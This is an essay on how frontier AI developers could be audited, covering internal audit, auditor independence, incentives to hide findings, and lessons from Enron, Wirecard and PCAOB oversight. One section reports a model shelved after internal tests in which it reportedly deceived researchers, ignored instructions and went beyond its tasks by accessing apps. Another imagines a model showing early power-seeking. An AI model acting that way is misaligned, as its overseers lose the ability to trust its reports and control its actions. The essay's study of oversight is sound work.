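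*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a paper by researchers at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, reports that by the end of 2025 developers had security certificates and outside evaluations of their models. It found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The paper rates governance audits, which companies had mostly neglected, as cheaper than audits of models. The conclusions of governance audits also stay valid for longer, because committees and decision rights change slowly, while people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards.

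The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires a company to make someone responsible for assuring its board that it manages severe risks adequately, but lets the company decide how to organise this. The accord that the White House announced in December 2026 also covers internal teams and board committees. Arcadia's researchers favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Outsourcing the whole job would reduce worries about independence but expose the company's secrets to more outsiders.

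### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's results in internal tests. The model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, identified the problem as the model's results in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

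OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is better evidence than a promise in a safety framework, because the company gave something up. Gangwar says OpenAI had been releasing models very quickly and expected this one to be much better at working without human help. But a model that ignores instructions and acts without permission is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. It would be stronger evidence if a company shelved a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who had never used it.

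The public learned that one model had failed and roughly how. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's phrase what the standard was, how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models had met it easily. They also cannot work out from one cancelled launch how often the company's checks miss a problem, since a model with a missed problem would look like an ordinary release. The decision not to sell a model also doesn't settle whether staff may use it inside the company.

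The tests were the kind of work a safety team does. An internal auditor would ask different questions, such as whether OpenAI applied the same standard to every recent model and whether anyone had tried to lower it for this one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Internal auditors could then ask to see how the company had dealt with the failures before that release. They would report what they found to the board, while people reading the news would know only that OpenAI had decided the new model was good enough.

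### Whose interests internal audit serves

Internal auditors are employees, and Raji and colleagues accept that they share an interest with the organisation they examine. A good reporting line reduces the pressure on them but cannot remove it, because they may still own shares in the company or hope for promotion.

Even honest auditors would serve the board, whose interests can differ from the public's. The IIA lists the public among a company's possible stakeholders, but lets the board decide how much risk to accept. Directors generally owe their legal duties to the company. Suppose the auditors warn that a profitable model has a small chance of contributing to an epidemic. The company can lose at most everything it owns, while the victims' losses could be far greater. The directors might understand the warning and still approve the release. In Bovens's terms, management would have given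 an account to the board, but the people at risk would have had no chance to question anyone.

One reply is that some AI companies have unusual boards that could, in principle, give more weight to the public. A trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit governs OpenAI. These arrangements may well improve decisions, and such boards would get more value from accurate internal audit reports. But the arrangements don't make the decisions visible, and the events of 2023 at OpenAI are a reason not to rely heavily on a board's formal independence.

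External auditors offer a more promising way to inform the public. They can use the internal auditors' records and spend their own limited time on the most doubtful areas. The IIA already requires heads of internal audit to coordinate with outside providers of assurance, but in practice such coordination is rare. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), published in the IIA's bulletin for directors, Tone at the Top, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 audit, risk and compliance professionals. In it, 60% said their organisations had not started to integrate their assurance work or were at an early stage, and only 9% described a mature system. Relying on internal work is also risky, because an external auditor who accepts it unchecked will repeat its mistakes with more authority. External auditors would need to redo some of the work, and their contract would have to let them tell the public when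 they disagreed with the internal team.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that neither kind of auditor is likely to find in the records. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board without spreading dangerous technical details. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors, but it would suit them, because a whistleblower often knows about only one incident and the auditors have the access to check for others.

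This channel works only if the board is willing to act. If the directors heard the warning and approved the release anyway, the engineer needs to be able to go to a regulator or another outside body without losing their job. Internal auditors need the same protection, since they may be the only employees who can prove that the board knew.

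## Why an auditor might not report what it finds

A developer can usually decline to rehire an external auditor or to let it see the next model, even though it can't demote the auditor for criticising a project as it could an employee. An auditor that knows this may find a serious problem and leave it out of the report, or describe it so mildly that nobody notices, and outsiders then can't distinguish the audit from one that found nothing.

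### Finding a problem and reporting it

Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This remains one of the two most cited definitions, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*. It can be written as a product:

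Audit quality = (chance of discovering a breach) × (chance of reporting it, once discovered)

Suppose one auditor discovers 90% of the serious breaches at AI companies but reports only half of them, while a less skilled auditor discovers 60% and reports them all. The public would hear about 45% of the breaches from the first auditor and 60% from the second. More expertise and deeper access help an auditor discover breaches, but they don't make it more willing to report them. Independence matters mainly because it affects that willingness.

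The chance that an auditor finds a problem is not completely separate from the chance that it reports one, because an auditor that doesn't want to deliver bad news can avoid looking for it. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues think this compromised the auditors' independence. If a company can steer the auditor away from a problem at the start, the auditor never has to decide whether to report it.

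DeAngelo defined quality as the market's estimate of this probability because people who rely on an audit can't observe the true figure. That estimate may be wrong, and the definition also doesn't account for false alarms. An auditor that reported a breach at every company it audited would have a perfect score, although its reports would be useless.

### Being independent and looking independent

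IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means the auditor reaches a conclusion without giving way to influences that compromise their judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's independence of mind.

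An auditor's visible ties to a developer don't always show whether the auditor is independent in practice. A researcher who owns shares in a developer might write a scathing report about it, while a researcher with no shares might soften a finding because a close friend runs the team responsible. Outsiders can't inspect either person's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly deal with visible facts such as shareholdings, fees and family ties. These rules don't cover pressures that their writers didn't think to include.

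Appearances still matter for accountability, because the public won't believe even an honest favourable report if it suspects the auditor of protecting its client. Such suspicion is hard to avoid in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that many of the experts hold shares in the companies that need auditing. Because many of these companies are private, a former employee who wants to become an auditor may be unable to sell the shares quickly.

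### Where the pressure comes from

The IESBA code lists five kinds of threat to independence: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, acting as the client's advocate, familiarity and intimidation. One relationship can create several of these at once, so it is more useful to look at how each pressure works in practice.

**Future fees.** An auditor whose contract guarantees payment whatever it concludes still has an interest in winning next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore regard such a guarantee as necessary but not enough. In 2025, a lawsuit and a congressional report alleged this kind of pressure in financial auditing. The allegations included a campaign by senior partners to keep a bank as a client, according to Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025). The bank failed weeks after receiving a clean audit.

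An accounting or security firm may audit a developer and also sell it advice. If the advice brings in more money than the audit, the firm may use the audit to keep the developer happy as a customer. Many people partly blame such an arrangement for the Enron scandal. A firm that hasn't yet sold the developer any advice but hopes to has the same reason to please it.

Like a developer's own safety staff, an outside assessor that helped to design a test is badly placed to judge it. It may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it, even if no money is involved. Few organisations have the expertise to assess frontier models, and some of them helped to shape the developers' practices. METR, for example, prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and many developers' policies now build on it. That is a weaker tie than designing one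 company's controls, but it could make METR slower to conclude that the whole approach is misguided.

After several years, an auditor knows which of the client's engineers give accurate answers and may stop checking what they say. Even if that trust is reasonable, the auditor can miss a problem. But experience with a company also helps an auditor understand its systems, and Raji and colleagues describe research on this trade-off between expertise and bias. A newcomer might need months to learn how a frontier developer trains and releases its models.

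A researcher who hopes to work for the developer may be reluctant to write up a damaging finding, even if the assessor's leadership is determined to publish it. Developers pay very well and recruit from the same small group of experts as auditors do. A waiting period before an auditor may join a client would reduce the temptation, but Brundage and colleagues worry that a long one might exclude too many qualified people. People also move from developers to auditors, and may end up auditing the decisions of old friends.

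Developers mostly give assessors access voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. This gives a developer more power than an ordinary client has. An auditor that loses one client's fees can look for another client, but only Anthropic can offer access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A developer could also limit access without refusing it outright, by offering a shorter testing period next time or a version of the model with fewer features, and blame the launch schedule.

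**Auditor shopping.** The pressures above act on a particular auditor, but shopping can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors sincerely consider a developer's safeguards inadequate and a fifth sincerely considers them good enough. If the developer can find out roughly what each auditor thinks before signing a contract, it will hire the fifth. The public will see one favourable report from an honest auditor and won't hear from the other four. Over time the lenient firm will also win more business, and its competitors will notice that leniency is the reason.

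### What honesty costs

A simple calculation shows when these pressures would lead an auditor to conceal a finding. Suppose the auditor cares only about money and has discovered something that the developer wants to hide. If it reports the finding, the developer may dismiss it. If it conceals the finding, somebody may later expose it. The auditor will report if

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens, *q* is the chance that an honest report will lead to dismissal, and *V* is the value of keeping the client.

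Suppose the client brings the auditor $1 million a year more in profit than the same staff could earn on other work. If the auditor expects this to continue indefinitely and discounts future income at 10% a year, the relationship is worth $1 million divided by 0.10, or $10 million. If reporting a finding carries a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting it is $5 million. Suppose also that concealing the finding carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $30 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of concealment is then $3 million, so the auditor conceals the finding.

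The numbers are invented, but they show what would change the decision. The auditor would report if the chance of exposure rose above about 17%, the loss from exposure rose above $50 million, or the chance of dismissal fell below 30%. A shorter relationship with the client would also favor reporting. If the auditor expected only five more years of work, the client would be worth about $3.8 million, and reporting would cost it $1.9 million in expectation.

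Real auditors have consciences and professional pride, and most would probably never do this calculation, but it shows how much an auditor gives up by being honest. An auditor can also reach the profitable conclusion without conscious dishonesty, by persuading itself that an ambiguous test result is nothing to worry about.

### The reply from reputation

Many economists think auditors have good commercial reasons to be honest, because an auditor's opinion is worth buying only if people believe it. DeAngelo's version of this argument, as Simunic and Stein (1986) explain it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, begins with competition for new clients. Auditing a company becomes cheaper as the auditor learns how the company works, so rival auditors bid less than their costs for the first year and expect to recover the money later. A client can take away those later profits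 by leaving early, which gives it power over the auditor.

DeAngelo's answer was that the auditor has other clients. If they discover that it covered up for one client, they may leave, because people no longer trust the auditor's approval. The profits from these other clients act as a "collateral bond", which the auditor may forfeit if it cheats. An auditor with many clients has more to lose, so DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

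Suppose the auditor in the example above has 20 other clients, each also worth $10 million, and that exposure would drive away half of them, a loss of $100 million. Even at a 10% chance of exposure, concealment would have an expected cost of $10 million, twice the cost of reporting, so the auditor would report. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) likewise treats a spread of fee income across many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

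Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing becomes much cheaper with practice, and that DeAngelo had paid little attention to why some companies want a better audit than others. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. A firm with a lot to lose has a reason to report the breaches it knows about, but having many clients doesn't by itself make its staff better at finding them.

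Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether auditors favour their most valuable clients, using data on 6,747 American companies that the largest accounting firms audited in 1996. Each client accounted for less than 0.2% of its audit firm's business, as measured by clients' sales, so they looked at the firms' 499 local offices, where a typical client accounted for about 8%. They then checked which of 2,439 companies that had made a loss or were losing cash had received a going-concern warning, which states that the company may not survive the next year. Clients that receive this warning are more likely to change auditors.

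Audit offices gave their biggest clients more warnings, after adjusting for financial health and other factors. If fear of losing fees had dominated, they would have given those clients fewer. Reynolds and Francis concluded that concern about reputation and lawsuits outweighed the fees. Auditing a large client badly can be dangerous, because a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms.

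This is good evidence against the idea that auditors always obey whoever pays them most. But the comparison is valid only if the offices were honest about their smaller clients, and a stricter report isn't necessarily more accurate. A going-concern warning also involves a prediction that events soon test. If an auditor gives no warning and the company goes bankrupt eight months later, anyone can see the mistake and whose name was on the report.

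An auditor's reputation also depends on how people react when its failures are exposed. When the Enron scandal broke, share prices fell at other companies that had used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, according to LaPlante (2007). This gives such companies a reason to want an auditor with a good reputation. But Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found no sign that auditors lost market share after the main US financial regulator took action against them, though they did tend to lose some after private lawsuits.

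The people who hire auditors may also want the truth. In listed companies, a committee of the board usually evaluates the auditor. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Audit Quality* that members of these committees value accurate opinions highly. This preference would lower the chance of dismissal in the calculation. It should help most with findings that threaten the company itself, because directors have less reason to reward an auditor for warning about harm to people outside it.

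### Applying the argument to frontier AI

DeAngelo's argument depends on how many other clients an auditor has, and there are very few frontier developers. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If a commercial auditor had all five as clients, each worth $10 million, and covered up for one, it would lose $40 million if exposure cost it the other four. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of concealment would be $4 million, less than the $5 million cost of honesty. Losing the protected client as well would raise the expected cost of concealment only to $5 million, equal to the cost of honesty.

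The small number of frontier developers also makes ordinary independence rules hard to meet. Brundage and colleagues report that people in other fields often become concerned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. It would need seven clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of customers. A large accounting firm already has thousands of such customers, so it would have more to lose from a scandal, although it might have to hire or subcontract the AI experts.

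The chance of exposure may be lower too. When a company's accounts are false, the missing money tends to become obvious eventually. But an auditor might conceal a weakness in a model's biological safeguards for years without any attacker exploiting it. If there were a 1% chance of a disaster, and a 50% chance that investigators would then trace it to the weakness the auditor hid, the chance of exposure by this route would be 0.5%. The expected cost of concealment in the original example would then be only $150,000.

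Even without a disaster, an employee could leak an unreported finding, or a second assessor could test the same model and reach a different conclusion. Users often find ways round a public model's safeguards soon after its release, which would embarrass an auditor that had called those safeguards strong. Concern for its reputation should therefore give an auditor a fairly strong reason to report honestly on claims that outsiders can test. That reason should be much weaker for claims about internal security or unreleased models, where the public most needs an auditor.

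Investors who lose money because of a false audit can sue the auditor or sell their shares in its other clients, but people who fall ill in an epidemic may never learn that the auditor existed. The auditor, like the developer, can't lose more than it owns, so a small firm worth $30 million has the same reason to be careful whether its silence might cause $50 million or $50 billion of damage.

Developers may still choose a strict auditor to impress investors and large customers. Simunic and Stein describe this motive in finance, where a company with honest managers may pay for an expensive audit to prove their honesty. A developer with strong safeguards has the same reason to choose a strict auditor. But this motive applies only to risks that its investors and customers care about and could judge from the auditor's report.

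### Assessors that take no fees

One response to these problems is to rely on non-profit assessors that refuse developers' money. METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Such an assessor has no fees to lose, but it still benefits from access to developers. They give METR significant amounts of free computing, which it uses for general research as well as evaluations. A non-profit that lost access to new models would also find it harder to attract researchers and might look less useful to its donors.

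METR's Elizabeth Barnes has acknowledged that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with some restrictions, such as excluding senior decision-makers. It has since stopped accepting donations from frontier developers' employees, but its researchers can still receive job offers from those developers. Barnes also said that METR has to compete with the developers for staff, and that their rising pay makes recruitment harder.

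Other assessors have made different choices. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which is which. One advantage of charging a fee is that the assessor relies less on donors, whom it may otherwise need to please. If those donors are worried about AI, the assessor might have a reason to exaggerate a danger rather than understate it.

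Some assessors do publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) used private material from Anthropic to review the risk report the company issued in February. METR said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that AI automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk. In particular, it thought Anthropic's survey of how people used the model was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

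METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own later tests of the model. The review shows that an assessor can criticise a developer it depends on for access. But METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion, which probably endangered the relationship less than telling the public that the model was dangerous would have.

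## What financial auditing shows

Financial auditing is the usual model for AI audits because it deals with the same problem. Someone who buys shares in a public company can't read its contracts or ask its bank how much money the company has. An auditor can do both, then gives an opinion on the company's accounts that outsiders rely on without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors under controlled terms.

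Financial auditing also has a long record. American laws of 1933 and 1934 required audited accounts after the stock market crash of 1929. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis said the market was worth about $1.7 trillion then, in today's money, and about $75 trillion now. He chairs the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Congress created the board after a scandal in which an auditor had known a good deal about its client's problems.

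### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and Enron, an energy trading company, was among its largest clients. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, of which about $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so it was judging controls that it helped to run.

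Some of the consulting was on deals that Andersen would later have to audit. Enron used partnerships, some controlled by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of these deals, on top of its audit fee.

In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that they could manage the risks, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). A month later, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron audit. Andersen had found much of the problem, but the people who understood it could not get the firm to act. Logothetis repeats the common criticism that Andersen's partners had strong personal financial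 incentives and that its local offices had become hard for the centre to control.

Andersen's audits of Enron complicate the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. The firm as a whole had far more to lose than Enron's fees, but the partners closest to Enron had a much larger stake in those fees than in the firm's reputation.

Enron's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year and saw no sign of trouble. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, the committee's former chairman, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

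Enron reported a $618 million quarterly loss in October 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but Andersen's reputation was too damaged for the firm to return, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

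In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, proposed to bar firms from auditing and consulting for the same client. The ban failed because members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding, according to Cray's article in a campaigning magazine, *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and the even larger collapse of the telecoms company WorldCom.

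The Act bans only some kinds of consulting. Among other things, an auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, act as its internal auditor or manage its staff. The auditor may sell the client certain other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance, and it may sell any service to companies it doesn't audit.

To keep auditors from becoming too familiar with clients, the Act makes the lead partner and the reviewing partner leave an audit after five years. The firm can stay for decades, as Congress only ordered a study of whether firms should rotate too. Under a cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

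The Act also moved the choice of auditor from management to an audit committee of directors who are independent of the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The company still pays the auditor, but the executives whose accounts are being audited should no longer control the fee.

The largest change was the creation of the PCAOB, which took over the writing of auditing standards from the accounting profession. It is a private non-profit body, supervised by the SEC, that can inspect and discipline audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read the files of selected audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. This is a back-check, an independent second examination of a sample of an auditor's work. Public companies and stockbrokers fund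 the PCAOB through a levy. The SEC set the levy at $306.0 million for 2026, including $280.3 million from public companies, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). An audit firm therefore cannot reduce the PCAOB's income by withholding a fee.

### Evidence on rotation

Studies provide only weak support for partner rotation. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on many American companies. They found no evidence that audits get worse, on average, over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improves them. When a new partner took over, fees tended to fall and hours to rise, as auditors did extra work to learn about the client.

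In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had better data on what auditors did, because they could see the corrections that auditors in China made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. A departing partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to clear up doubtful items, and a back-check could create the same reason without replacing the partner.

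Requiring a company to replace its whole audit firm is more disruptive. Italy has required this for decades, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year while charging about 16% less. They later made up for the discount with higher fees. The accounts were of lower quality in the first three years of an engagement than in later years.

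### Evidence on inspections

The evidence for inspections is stronger, partly because some foreign governments blocked the PCAOB from inspecting auditors, which made a comparison possible. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign companies that sell shares in the United States and whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but the results are consistent with inspections making auditors more willing to report bad news.

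The Act also drove weak auditors out of the market for auditing public companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left and found that they had been worse than those that stayed. When their former clients hired a new auditor, it was more likely to warn that the company might not survive.

Investors and clients seem to value inspection as well. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the new regime's staggered introduction and found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the regime covered that company. Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share*, found that non-American auditors gained roughly 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published an inspection report on them. Both studies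 measure trust, which could rise even if audits stayed the same, but together with Lamoreaux's results on auditors' behaviour, they make a fairly good case that inspections helped.

### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Deficiency rates have fallen quickly at the six largest firms, according to figures collected in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

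| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results elsewhere are worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the stockbroker audits they examined in 2025. Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so none of these figures estimates how common problems are in audits generally.

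EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, also describes the falling rates as a sign of progress. But *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions whether all of the improvement is real. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall to 8% was random, although this calculation can't rule out a change in how inspectors chose the audits.

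The reports' dates are also odd. The year before, all four had carried the same date in February, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board, and then before the SEC, and the law keeps these challenges secret. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the board may have removed findings its staff had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

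Some of the improvement is probably real. BDO's rate had already dropped from 86% to 60% under the previous board, and the PCAOB's acting chair announced in 2025, before the new leadership arrived, that preliminary results for that year were better. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 20% to 8% reflects real improvement, and their information comes from an overseer whose independence has become doubtful.

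### The PCAOB under political pressure

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax-and-spending bill that would have merged the PCAOB into the SEC. The clause failed in June because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it broke the limits on what a budget bill may contain (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*). Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, had warned that the change could disrupt inspections for years, according to CFO Dive.

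The PCAOB survived, but the SEC replaced all but one of its board members. The SEC has been able to remove members without good cause since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected them. The new chair, Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. His knowledge of audits is useful, but he now oversees his former firm. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

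In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argued for the cuts by asking why falling deficiency rates shouldn't justify a smaller budget if rising rates had justified a larger one. The deficiency rate is an awkward measure to base a budget on, because the overseer then has a reason to find too many deficiencies, and politicians who want a smaller overseer have a reason to prefer that it find few.

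The new board has moved to loosen some oversight. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it set up five specialised enforcement units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

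Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audit files mainly to confirm how that system works in practice. He argues, reasonably, that a small sample that isn't chosen statistically is weak evidence about a whole firm, and that Andersen's failure was a failure of its system. But findings about quality control are normally confidential, so the change could shift the PCAOB's effort towards matters the public can't see, though he says he does not intend this. Inspecting systems instead of audits also brings back Power's worry about auditors who confirm that the records are in order.

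### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, failed under rules that already reflected many lessons from Enron. European law restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients and generally limited how long a firm could audit the same company, and Germany had a public body that oversaw auditors. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts every year for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trust in the Philippines, could not be found. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

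At Enron, people inside the audit firm knew about the trouble. At Wirecard, the auditor, EY, seems to have missed it. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming with the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold much of the money. Rules about consulting and rotation don't help much when an auditor accepts its client's paperwork without checking it. An auditor that trusted an AI developer's list of its model releases would make the same mistake.

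Outsiders were the first to question Wirecard's accounts. The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about them since 2015, and investors who bet on a fall in the share price had also investigated the company. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the money. A second auditor with a narrower question thus got further than years of routine audits had. In 2023 Germany's audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

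### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accounting rules define when a company may count a sale as revenue, but frontier AI has no equivalent rule for when a model's safeguards are good enough. As with internal audit, the comparison therefore works better for claims about procedure than for claims about adequacy. Finance also requires some judgements of adequacy, such as estimates of what an asset will be worth, and these are hard to audit even with settled standards. In 2025, inspectors found that poor testing of estimates was among the most common failings at both BDO and Grant Thornton.

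Finance has thousands of companies to audit, and frontier AI has only a handful. Losing a client would therefore hurt an AI auditor more, as the earlier calculation showed, and researchers have too few cases for the kind of study that supports PCAOB inspections. But having so few developers makes back-checks easier. The PCAOB projected that it would inspect 930 audits in 2024, which is only a fraction of those it oversees. An overseer for AI could examine every audit of every frontier developer, so no auditor could expect to go unchecked. But punishing a bad auditor would be harder. Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms, and a regulator with only three or four qualified AI auditors might hesitate to remove one.

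The rule on audit committees doesn't suit AI developers well. In financial auditing, independent directors choose the auditor on behalf of shareholders, whom false accounts would hurt. But a developer's directors don't represent the wider public, even when they are independent of management. Keeping executives from choosing the auditor still makes sense, but someone with a duty to the public would have to share in the decision.

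Hidden weaknesses in a developer's safeguards are also less likely than false accounts to come to light, and investors can't easily bet against a company whose shares aren't publicly traded, as they bet against Wirecard. AI auditing would therefore have to rely more on inspections than finance does. The case for banning auditors from auditing their own advice holds despite these differences, since it doesn't depend on how many clients there are or who is harmed. Rotating auditors seems less worthwhile for AI, because few people have the necessary expertise and rotation has shown only small benefits in finance.

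Companies publish audited accounts once a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system could make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Reforms in finance have also mostly followed disasters. Congress acted in the 1930s after the crash and in 2002 after Enron, though it had resisted Levitt's milder reform two years before Enron's collapse led it to act. Investors lost a great deal of money each time, but the markets recovered. If the first large failure of an AI audit contributed to an epidemic, better rules afterwards would not undo the deaths.

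### Audits that began before the standards

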